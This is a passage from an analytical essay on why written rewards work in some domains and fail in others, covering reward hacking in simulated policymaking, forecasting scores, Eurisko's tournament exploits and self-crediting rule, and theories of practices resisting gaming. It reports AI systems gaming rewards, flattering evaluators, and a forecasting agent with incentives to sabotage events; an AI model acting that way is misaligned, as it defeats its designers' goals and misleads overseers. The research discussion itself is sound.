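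The later plans often scored lower and looked more respectable. In the environments for drug patents and credit cards, the model kept the same basic exploit and adapted its wording to each patch. Liu and colleagues attribute this to patches that banned the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact. In a hypothetical case, a patch might forbid travelers to book a ticket to a city they don't intend to visit, and the next plan could recommend a "flexible itinerary" that lets them end the journey early. A patch that made the fare depend on the distance flown would remove the incentive.

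The drug patent environment lets us compare the simulated patches with real ones. Under American law, a brand-name company that sues over a patent can delay approval of a generic competitor for up to 30 months. Companies had found ways to obtain several such delays for one drug. The first patch in the simulation closed this loophole, as Congress had done in 2003. The next patches limited what brand-name companies could pay generic ones to stay off the market. The Supreme Court opened such payments to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress had not passed by 2026.

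The similarity is striking, but the researchers chose this case to examine in detail, and they say only that the order tends to match. They also suggest that a government could run a model against a draft law and fix the loopholes before anyone used them, provided that legal experts checked what the model found.

These findings come from a simulation and may not hold for real institutions. Gemini 3 Flash both scored the plans and decided whether they matched the removed patches. Its decisions about matches agreed with human judgment in 93 of 100 sampled comparisons. People also accepted about 90 percent of the actions it had extracted from a sample of plans. These checks support the measurements, but they don't show that the plans would work on an actual airline or drug regulator.

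The model might also have learned to exploit the simulator. The researchers checked this by asking the model which of two plans the simulator would score higher, and it didn't reliably choose correctly. This is some evidence against exploitation, but a model can learn to write what a judge favors without being able to predict the scores when asked. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage.

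The simulated institutions also had fewer ways to respond than real ones do. A court can decide that a scheme defeats the purpose of a law even if no clause forbids it, much as the umpire ruled against Reddy Mack. In SocioHack, a valid plan kept its score, and the institution could only write another patch for the next round.

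## Other explanations of where rewards work

Go and drug patents differ in how quickly results arrive and whether they can be repeated, as well as in how well their rules define success. A computer can score a finished game of Go almost instantly and then play another. A legislature may wait years to learn whether a patent law has made medicines cheaper, and it can't run those years again with a different law. Either faster results or the chance to repeat might explain why written rewards work so much better in Go. To tell whether the rules themselves matter, we need cases where each explanation would lead us to expect a different result.

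### Cheap and reliable checking

Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku may take an hour to fill in and a minute to verify. Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He thinks the best tasks have five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, a computer can run many checks at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and it ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. His argument isn't limited to games, and one of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length 1.

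Clear rules don't guarantee quick checking, because success can be well defined but slow to check. Wei mentions a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to evaluate. A designer could define success exactly, say as fewer deaths over the next 20 years, but would have no usable reward until the 20 years were up. In chess, whether a move throws away a won position depends only on the rules, but computers can't generally work out the answer with 30 pieces on the board. A designer could define a reward for avoiding such mistakes but couldn't generally calculate it.

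CoastRunners has the opposite problem. Software can instantly read the scores of any number of boats at once and rank them, but the score doesn't track how well a boat races. Fast checking therefore only helped the program find the lagoon sooner. Wei's conditions exclude this case because they require agreement about which solutions are good and a check that matches their quality. To that extent, his explanation includes the specification claim and mostly adds the requirement that checking be fast.

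Wei also says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. No rulebook defines a working website, so this example would suggest that rewards work where results are easy to check, rather than where there are rules. But someone clicking around the site for ten minutes probably wouldn't notice that it was leaking private messages.

### Unlimited practice

Perhaps whether rewards work depends on how often a program can try a task. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thinks it depends on how far an AI can "practice" the task. The environment has to let it start again, make many attempts, and earn a reward for them. If this is the whole explanation, rewards should work in any good simulator and fail wherever a program gets only one attempt.

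Elections distinguish this explanation from the specification claim. The law defines who has won about as clearly as the rules of Go do, at least when nobody disputes the count. But a campaign manager can't rerun a campaign with a different advertisement, so a program could not learn to win elections the way AlphaGo Zero learned to win at Go.

Practice isn't enough, though. A program can restart NetHack any number of times and never see a win to learn from. Through practice, the hide-and-seek teams found faults in the simulated physics as well as ways to build better shelters. More attempts bring a program closer to the highest reward available, which is good only if the designers wanted the behavior that earns it.

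### A contract to move boxes

Economists have studied a similar problem with employees for decades. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward to a contract. Ideally, an employer would write a complete contract, which fixes the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. In practice, people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

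On this account, a reward works if it covers nearly every situation or if something outside it fills the gaps. Chess software fits the account because so little can happen on a chessboard that a reward can cover nearly all of it. The pea contract defines delivery exactly, but it still goes wrong.

The explanations are easier to tell apart in a case that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from earlier work on AI safety. A robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. One day it knocks over a vase in its path because the reward doesn't cover vases. A human mover whose contract offers the same reward walks around the vase. She knows her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, and she might feel ashamed. Lawyers would say her contract has implied terms, which courts and customs supply. The written reward is the same for both movers, so the specification claim can't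 explain why it works for only one of them.

Writing the missing norms into the reward would not fully solve the problem, because norms depend on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase. In *Alignment is social*, a 2025 talk, Hadfield proposes building AI that can work out what a community accepts, much as a newcomer does. Her example is an image generator that was told not to draw only white men and applied this instruction to German soldiers of 1943. A graphic designer would have known better or asked what the pictures were for. Language models have learned a lot about people's expectations from human writing, and many would presumably spare the vase. But the large differences between models' cheating rates on the same tasks suggest that developers can't take such behavior for granted.

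### The teacher's bonus

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer can do better by rewarding the measurable tasks less strongly than it could. Their example is a teacher whose pay might depend on test scores.

Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary works 40 hours a week, half on tested material and half on creative problem-solving. In both areas, the first 20 hours are worth 3 points each to her students, and further hours are worth 1 point each. Her week is worth 60 + 60 = 120 points. She is then offered a bonus for test scores, so she works 45 hours, 40 of them on tested material. Those 40 hours are worth 60 + 20 = 80 points and the 5 hours of problem-solving are worth 15, for a total of 95. Test scores go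 up, but her week is worth 25 points less to her students.

A more accurate test of the same material would not fix this. Holmström and Milgrom's result predicts that an exact reward for one part of a job can make the whole job go worse, whereas someone who accepted the specification claim might expect a reward to improve as designers define more of success exactly. In another example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper, a garage pays mechanics for each completed repair. The garage can count repairs perfectly, but the payment encourages mechanics to tell customers that their cars need work when they don't.

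This remedy is harder to apply to AI. A fixed salary works for the teacher because she has her own reasons to teach well, but a program that received the same reward whatever it did would learn nothing. As a compromise for self-driving cars, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest weakening the reward for speed so that less reliable rewards for cooperating with other drivers can have an effect.

### An honest 70 percent

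Forecasting is the hardest case for the specification claim, at least if the claim is about games. The events happen in the open world, where no set of rules determines the outcome, yet a designer can write a reward under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

A program might have to estimate how likely a company is to open a new factory by June. The Brier score counts the outcome as 1 if the factory opens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the factory opens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the program's reward is the negative of its score.

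If the program's estimate is 70 percent and it reports 70 percent, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 90 percent instead, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, a program whose estimate is q and that reports p has an expected loss of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only if p equals q. A scoring rule is strictly proper if honest reporting is always the single best policy, as it is here.

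The squaring is essential. If the designer used the plain gap instead, a program that believed 70 percent would do best by claiming certainty.

| Forecast | Expected loss with squared gap | Expected loss with plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score also rewards knowledge. Suppose the program reads the local news and learns to divide such factories into two equal groups, one with a 90 percent chance of opening on time and the other with a 50 percent chance. Its honest forecasts now lose 0.09 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.17 instead of 0.21.

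Written rewards work in forecasting, so they don't work only in games. Forecasting is still consistent with the broader claim that rewards work only where success can be specified, because each question comes with resolution criteria that state what counts as a yes. But these criteria define only the right answer. In a question about a factory, they don't list what might happen to it, whereas the rules of chess define the possible moves.

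### Learning from outcomes

Forecasting fits the other explanations only partly. Nobody can check a forecast about June until June, and each check is noisy, because events with a 70 percent chance fail to happen three times in ten. Even so, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports success in training a fairly small language model on outcomes alone. The model matched the accuracy of leading models and was better calibrated. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events it calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.)

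Designers can avoid the wait by using questions whose answers they already know, provided that the program can't look them up. A limited amount of practice can also be enough. A training recipe in Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* uses only 1,024 questions, with 32 forecasts per question on each of two passes, and most of the improvement comes in the first pass. However, the model has already learned a great deal from text before this training starts.

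A proper score does not guarantee good training. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) reports that using such a score as the reward makes calibration worse in practice. A common training method has the program answer the same question several times and strengthens the answers that received a higher reward than the average. The method usually also divides each answer's difference from the average by the spread of rewards for that question, and this division can be enough to make calibration worse.

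Suppose the program answers 60 percent and 80 percent about an event with a 70 percent chance. If the event happens, the higher forecast scores better by 0.12, and if it doesn't, the higher forecast scores worse by 0.28. Since 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.3 × 0.28, these differences balance on average, and training favors neither forecast. The division makes the two differences the same size. The higher forecast still scores better seven times in ten, so training now pushes the program toward 100 percent. The Brier score is still proper, but the program is no longer learning from it. The training in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* leaves out this division.

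### The Metaculus contests of 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. In spring 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI bots on 99 questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, and a gap that small could be luck. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a summer gap of only 0.26 points, also well within the range of luck. Individually, the professionals were still ahead, with nine of the ten beating every bot in the spring and four doing so in the summer.

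Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup in which people and bots compete together. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by de Neufville, who works with the company Preseen, reports that a Preseen bot came third in the spring cup. An AI won the summer cup, the first to do so, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville wrote before the summer cup ended that such results were more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head competitions.

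The contests are better evidence about AI's forecasting ability than about rewards. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting company Mantic says the most successful approach had been to give a general-purpose language model tools for gathering relevant information. As far as Mantic knew, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast. The evidence that a proper score works as a reward therefore comes mainly from the training experiments, which are fewer and less consistent.

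A contest can also remove a proper score's incentive for honesty if forecasters care only about coming first. Suppose two forecasters both believe 70 percent and one reports it. The other reports 80 percent, which raises her expected loss from 0.21 to 0.22 but gives her a 70 percent chance of beating her rival on that question. Designers of forecasting contests should therefore reward the score rather than the win, although in CoastRunners the designers would have done better to reward the win.

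### Unclear questions and forecasters with influence

Calculating a Brier score requires a definite yes or no outcome. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains about people gaming the resolution criteria on prediction markets and Metaculus. One Metaculus question in the spring was whether OpenAI would file, before March 15, a registration statement for selling shares to the public. American companies can submit a confidential draft first, so the criteria for such a question need to specify whether a draft counts.

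Suppose the criteria for a similar question don't specify whether a draft filing counts. A forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a public filing and a 20 percent chance of only a draft, and that the judge is equally likely to accept or reject a draft. The reward encourages her to forecast the judge's decision honestly, so her best forecast is 50 + 10 = 60 percent, which is too high for a reader who wants to know about a public filing. Metaculus left out questions with resolution problems when it compared the professionals and bots, so the close results apply to questions that people had managed to settle.

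Observing what happens can't settle some of the questions people care about most. Alexander's example is whether electing Democrats would hurt the economy. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue, so a forecaster could correctly predict that a Democratic win and a bad economy will go together without knowing whether one causes the other. Nobody can observe the same year with a different winner. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can load a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. They chose a game because they can replay it, and that reason supports the explanation from practice over the one from rules.

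A forecaster who can influence events can improve her score by making them more predictable, which is more troubling. An honest forecaster expects to lose q(1 − q), which is small when q is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the program forecasting the factory can also send email to the builders. If it raises the chance of opening on time from 70 to 95 percent, its expected loss falls from 0.21 to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Lowering the chance to 5 percent would reduce the loss by the same amount, so the program would have a reason to sabotage the construction as well as to help it, even though its forecasts would be honest in both cases.

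Even a program that can only publish forecasts may influence the events it predicts. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Training on past questions avoids this, because no forecast can change what has already happened. As with chess software, the program can improve its result only by giving a better answer. Metaculus took a related precaution when it hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, which could otherwise have earned good scores by copying them.

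### What collections of failures leave out

Counting reward failures in games and elsewhere can't show where rewards work better, because researchers have trained many more programs in games. Suppose they trained 1,000 programs in games and 50 elsewhere, and 20 of the first group and 5 of the second hacked their rewards. There would be four times as many failures in games, even though the failure rate would be 2 percent in games and 10 percent elsewhere.

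Some failures are also much easier to see than others. Anyone who watches a burning boat circle a lagoon knows that something has gone wrong. If a program recommended an unnecessary medical test to one patient in fifty, someone would have to compare many records to notice. Suppose researchers notice 90 percent of the hacks in games but only 20 percent of the others. The list would then have 18 failures from games and 1 from elsewhere.

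Dharna and colleagues don't present their collection as a census, and they mostly left out tests staged to see whether a model would misbehave. The collection includes some successes, such as AlphaGo's, but only surprising ones. It leaves out programs that learned to do what their designers expected, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Lists of successes have a similar bias. Wei supports his argument by pointing out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to verify. He also notes that a benchmark without a fast, reliable check would struggle to become popular. Researchers may therefore have made less progress on hard-to-check tasks partly because they tried fewer of them. Comparing failure rates would require a record of everything researchers had trained in each domain, including the programs that worked.

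## Whether practices resist gaming better

A record of everything researchers had trained would also help to test the resistance claim, provided that it included how often teachers, doctors or scientists noticed an exploit and refused to count it. Without one, the claim rests mostly on an argument:

1. In a game, whatever the rules permit counts.
2. In a practice, work that meets the written measure but not the shared standard does not count as good work.
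3. Practitioners can tell the difference and have the authority to act on it.
4. So an exploit that would stand in a game fails in a practice.

The example of the teacher who rejects the spelling program's three hundred cats fits this argument, but it is almost too convenient, because anyone could spot the exploit and nobody gains by ignoring it.

### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Peli Grietzer gives the most developed argument for something like this, in an essay in The Gradient that likens a healthy practice to a filter. Grietzer starts from Tao's remark that good mathematics leads to more good mathematics. A mathematician who cares about the subject wants it to flourish, and she tries to help mainly by doing good mathematics. Grietzer calls this "promote x x-ingly". The formula applies widely. For example, art is the artistic promotion of art, and people who care about honesty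 promote it honestly.

The formula is practical only if good work brings about more good work, which Grietzer calls the material efficacy condition. Of all the mathematics somebody could do today, the best must also be roughly the most useful for the subject's future. This is usually plausible, because a good proof tends to contain a method that other people can use. Grietzer admits exceptions. Suppose a billionaire promises $100 billion to mathematical research if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. Almost nothing else Lurie could do would help mathematics as much, but the long division would still be dull mathematics.

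When the condition holds, people shape mathematics by producing work that others want to build on, and the field's future doesn't depend on any one person's plan. An exploit should have little influence on what others build. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, proving it may add to the author's publications, but other mathematicians will drop the theorem as soon as they notice the contradiction.

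Grietzer is less sure which supporting acts belong to a practice. A mathematician working on a proof picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office, and perhaps buys amphetamines. An AI working on a proof might open a programming console, search the web for papers, or harvest the Earth for computing power. Grietzer thinks mathematics plausibly has natural boundaries that exclude taking over the planet, but doesn't claim to know exactly where they lie. This uncertainty leaves a serious gap in the claim that practices resist gaming better, because an agent can cheat in the supporting acts and still produce excellent work. If a program stole a beautiful proof from another laboratory's computer, mathematicians reading it would find nothing wrong.

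Grietzer suggests that supporting a practice can itself be a practice, as a couples' therapist has standards that differ from the couple's. But a therapist AI that cared only about one couple might take resources from everybody else to help them. Grietzer therefore also relies on virtues that apply to every activity, such as honesty and kindness, and proposes that the agent score each action for how honest it is, up to some limit, and add a score for how honest the agent expects its future actions to be, up to a smaller limit.

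Suppose an answer can score up to 10 for its own honesty and up to 3 for making the agent more honest later. A lie that would somehow make the agent more honest for years scores at most 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent prefers a truthful answer that scores 9 + 0 = 9. An agent that simply maximized honesty over its lifetime would tell the lie. The agent with these limits would still give up a little honesty now for a large gain later, choosing 8 + 3 = 11 over 9 + 1 = 10.

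### Scientists who lie for the truth

Grietzer's main example of the filter at work is science. Grietzer writes that scientists devoted to maximizing truth would predictably turn to fraud and propaganda, and credits this result to Liam Kofi Bright. But *On fraud* (Bright 2016) makes the weaker claim that a sincere wish to spread the truth "may well" lead to more fraud, and its model covers only what scientists publish.

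In Bright's model, every scientist in a field investigates the same question and gets a result that favors one answer. Each scientist then announces an answer, and commits fraud if it isn't the one her result favors. The field settles on an answer by something like an election. Credit seekers want the field to settle on the answer they announced, while truth seekers want it to settle on the true answer, whoever announced it.

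Suppose three scientists are studying whether a higher minimum wage increases unemployment, and the majority decides. One of them, Ann, has data that favor "yes", but she distrusts the data and believes the answer is "no". Fraud carries a small risk of punishment. Her best choice depends on what she wants and on what she expects the other two to announce.

| The other two announce | Ann wants credit | Ann wants the truth to win |
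|---|---|---|
| One "yes", one "no" | "Yes" (honest) | "No" (fraud) |
| Both "no" | "No" (fraud) | "Yes" (honest) |

If the others are split, Ann's announcement decides the outcome. If she wants credit, she will be on the winning side whatever she announces, so she has no reason to risk punishment. If she wants the truth to win, she has to lie to get the right answer accepted. When the others all agree, she can't change the outcome, and she gains by joining them only if she wants credit.

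Bright calls the truth seeker's fraud a noble lie. Scientists who want the truth are tempted to lie when they have influence, and in real science a few people have a great deal of it. A truth seeker who fully trusted her own results would never be tempted, but Bright doubts that scientists should be that sure of themselves. As a historical example, Bright cites seventeenth- and eighteenth-century makers of scientific atlases, who often drew an ideal specimen instead of the one in front of them so that readers wouldn't mistake a single specimen's peculiarities for typical features. They did this openly because other scientists approved of it.

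The model supports Grietzer's view that science needs people to report honestly even when they think they know better. It also shows that the filter can miss fraud. Ann's colleagues see her announcement but not the result she got, so her fraud looks like ordinary research to them. If she was right to distrust her data, they will even end up with the right answer.

### Eurisko's asteroids

The umpire's ruling against Reddy Mack, discussed earlier, is one exception to the claim that whatever the rules permit counts in a game. A longer dispute, involving exploits found by a computer program, suggests that players can behave much like practitioners.

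In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, entered a tournament of the science-fiction war game Traveller in San Mateo, California. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat had never played, but his program Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them and drew lessons from the results. Every morning he threw out the lessons he thought were wrong and reinforced those he liked. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the winning fleet and Eurisko 40 percent, but said that Eurisko had found all the loopholes.

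Most of the other players brought about 20 large, fairly agile ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small missiles. *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's reconstruction, counts 89 of them as hollowed-out asteroids, which the rules made cheap to build. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of the enemy's, leaving 81 ships against 15, and after four exchanges Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had 1.

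Some of the designs depended on oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, so the ship still had enough crew to fight. Another design was a tiny, agile boat that almost no enemy ship could hit. If Eurisko's side was losing, the boat could hold the line alone while the other ships withdrew for repairs, and the battle could start again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who did some calculations and surrendered.

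Eurisko's win stood, though it didn't make Eurisko the undisputed national champion, because that year had two other big tournaments and no play-off. Lenat reports that the tournament's directors were chagrined. The directors then set about changing the rules. Housman, who ran tournament play, proposed 15 changes in a draft titled *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982). These included banning repairs during battle, limiting each missile launcher's ammunition, and giving every ship some chance of hitting the boats that nobody could hit. He complained that some games had lasted more than 400 turns without a result. Players knocked out of the main event had tried the changes in other matches, and he said they liked them.

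In Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), Lenat recalled that the directors announced the final rules for 1982 only about a week before the tournament. Eurisko won again, with fast ships that had no armor. *Nature of Heuristics II*, one of Lenat's own papers, says that the changes created more loopholes than they closed. For example, a damaged ship could slow the whole fleet, so one of Eurisko's ships sank itself when it was hit. The simulated institutions that patched their regulations had a similar problem.

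The organizers finally asked Lenat not to compete again. He told Johnson they had said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. He did not enter. The organizers also kept repairing the rules. Published corrections, which Tom R quotes in a mailing-list message, prohibit fleets that rely on detachable fuel tanks to travel the required distance.

So the principle that whatever the rules permit counts is true only of a finished match. Traveller players shared an idea of a good space battle that no rule stated, and they changed the rules to fit it. When that failed, they got rid of the player. People in a practice may still respond faster, because mathematicians can dismiss a worthless paper the day they read it, while the Traveller players had to accept the result of a whole tournament before they could respond. But baseball's umpire responded on the spot, so the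 speed depends partly on how much discretion a game gives its officials.

Refusing an exploit can also be a way to keep outsiders from winning. In *How David Beats Goliath*, an online discussion of an article that cast Lenat as the underdog, one commenter wrote that if a rich, established player had hired a computer scientist to design an unbeatable fleet, people would have called it foul play and welcomed a change in the rules. This is a fair point, and it applies equally to practices. A new method that experienced practitioners dislike may be an exploit, or it may only be better than theirs. In this case, Lenat says that a less extreme fleet of the same sort came second in 1981, so the new rules hurt at least one other player too, which is some evidence against mere prejudice.

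### Paying for the measure

Practitioners can refuse to call something good work, but somebody else may still pay for it. MacIntyre's warning about institutions applies here. A school may renew its contract for the spelling program because the points went up, whatever the teacher thinks of it, so an exploit that fails as teaching can still make money.

Institutions can even select for exploits that don't, on average, benefit the people who use them. *Cumulative advantage and the incentive to commit fraud in science* uses a mathematical model to study how scientists build careers. In the model, questionable research may not be worth the risk for any single paper but may be worthwhile over a career, because people who already have status gain more of it more easily. Career bottlenecks, such as getting a first permanent job, can also favor people who take risks.

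A made-up example shows how a bottleneck could do this. A hundred young scientists work carefully, and each publishes four papers. Another hundred cut corners. Half of them publish six papers and the other half get caught and publish none, so the group averages only three. If universities hire only candidates with at least five papers, all 50 people they hire will have cut corners. These people will then train students and review papers, and may be reluctant to enforce a standard that would have excluded them.

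Grietzer describes a government that tries to protect democracy by setting up a secret police force to find and kill people who agitate against it. The government increases the force's budget whenever the force convincingly reports finding an agitator, so the police have a strong incentive to keep finding them. Grietzer uses the example to argue for promoting democracy by democratic means, but it is also a clear case of reward hacking by an institution. Voters could recognize that the force was undermining democracy and still be unable to cut off its funding.

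One reply is that institutions often base rewards on practitioners' judgment instead of a count. Journals ask scientists to review papers, and universities ask for letters about candidates for promotion. In such cases, practitioners who refuse to credit an exploit can deny the person who used it money as well as praise. This reply works for a department that reads its candidates' papers, but not for one that only counts them.

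Grietzer's billionaire example shows that payment can also distort the work of people who care about a practice. If the grant is large enough, a devoted mathematician will do long division for the sake of mathematics, and her colleagues may thank her, even if nobody is deceived about the value of the division.

### Slow, deceived and outnumbered judges

Practitioners also have to notice the exploit. Like the people fooled by the hovering robot hand, they may have the right standard but lack the evidence to apply it. Ann's colleagues could be excellent economists and still not know that she had reversed her result.

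Resistance to gaming also depends on how many submissions the judges can check. Suppose a journal has 20 reviewers who can each check five papers a week, and it normally receives 80 papers a week, so the reviewers can read them all. If authors start using AI and submit 1,000 papers a week, the reviewers can read only 100. The editor could publish some of the other 900 unread, which would let exploits in, or reject them all, which would discard good work too. She could also have a program choose which papers the reviewers see, but authors would then learn to write for the program.

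Bright notes that scientists may be unable to track exactly how well the literature supports each answer, and may have only a rough idea of which one it favors. Policy makers and companies have even less information. The model therefore assumes that an extra announcement in favor of an answer never makes that answer less likely to win. In a field that worked this way, a program that could publish under many names could win the election simply by outnumbering the honest scientists, without deceiving anyone about any experiment.

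A practice can catch gaming late because it doesn't have to decide quickly. Other scientists may try to repeat an important experiment years later, and journals can retract a paper long after printing it. Late correction protects the practice's knowledge better than its rewards. If a university gives a scientist a permanent job two years after a paper is published and the journal retracts it after five, the exploit has still worked for the scientist. A learning program may have trained on a rewarded exploit millions of times before anyone corrects it.

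The scientists best placed to reject an exploit are often the most influential ones. In Bright's model, they also have the strongest reason to tell a noble lie, because their announcements are the most likely to change what the field believes. Bright suggests that a less hierarchical science might reduce this temptation. But it might also leave nobody with enough authority to reject an exploit that many people had adopted.

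### Three meanings of resistance

A program may keep exploiting a practice even if practitioners notice every exploit and no institution pays for one, because "resisting" an exploit can mean three things: the community refuses to count it, the reward signal doesn't register it as success, or the agent has no tendency to exploit anything.

The argument supports the first of these. It explains why a teacher can reject three hundred cats without waiting for a rule change, and it holds regardless of how the program was trained. The objections limit where this happens but don't rule it out. Even so, the contrast with games is weaker than it looked, because Traveller's players also refused exploits.

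If the program is rewarded for correct spellings, the teacher's opinion has no effect on what it learns. Making her approval the reward would train the program to obtain approval, which is also a proxy and can lead to flattery, as it did in some versions of ChatGPT. A shared standard helps people recognize a bad answer once they have examined it, but training on their approval rewards the program for bad answers that pass their examination.

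Grietzer sketches a way to train an AI that uses experts' judgment more carefully. A reward model, probably built from a language model, rates actions for a quality such as kindness. The total reward levels off, so the AI can't gain unlimited reward by piling up kind acts. Once the AI has improved, developers build a new reward model from it, and human experts judge whether the new model captures kindness better than the old one. The developers can then repeat the process. Grietzer adds that the AI must be able to become more capable without becoming less kind, as an engineering manager can learn to be more effective without becoming ruthless.

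This plan has an advantage over a fixed reward because the experts can revise the standard as they learn, much as members of a practice do. But their approval is still a proxy. Suppose they recognize 95 percent of the flattery that resembles kindness. The other 5 percent gets full reward, so training encourages more of it. The next reward model may be better in every way the experts can see, so they will reasonably approve it, even though it still rewards the flattery they missed. Revising the standard helps only if the experts discover what they are missing faster than the program learns to exploit it.

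Eurisko is a small example of how an expert can correct a reward. It rated its own rules of thumb for usefulness, and one new rule soon had a score of 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what was so good about the rule. He watched it closely and found that whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it got credit for other rules' work.

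Lenat used his own judgment to identify the exploit, but he had to restrict the program to prevent it. Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, so they could have changed any ordinary safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't change it. This kept the scoring out of the agent's reach, which is one of the features of a closed domain.

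The remaining possibility, an agent that doesn't want to exploit, is closest to what Grietzer hopes for. An AI that cared about mathematics the way a good mathematician does would have no use for an empty theorem, even if every reviewer accepted it. Grietzer thinks this character could be stable under training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever succeeds, so if good mathematics leads to more opportunities for good mathematics, success will strengthen the habit of doing it. But this depends on good work succeeding more reliably than exploits. In a field that measures success by the number of papers, the same process would strengthen the habit of producing papers.

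*Aligning to Virtues*, a 2026 forum post, makes a similar proposal for AI in general. It contrasts a rule against lying with the virtue of honesty. Someone who follows the rule can still mislead people with true statements, while an honest person tries to make sure that others understand her correctly. On a programming task with a faulty test, the rule might only stop a model from claiming to have fixed the bug. An honest model would also tell the user that the test was wrong.

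The post concedes that virtues leave an AI more freedom to decide, which makes it harder to tell whether the training has worked. One commenter objects that people who agree that honesty is good may still disagree about what it requires. Another believes that reinforcement learning is "almost inherently corrosive to virtue", because it wears down any inclination to resist temptation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that gaming increased after such training, which gives this worry some support. But "inherently" seems too strong, since some heavily trained models hardly ever cheated in Gray Swan's scenarios. The standards of a practice can explain this only if the developers managed to train those standards into the models.
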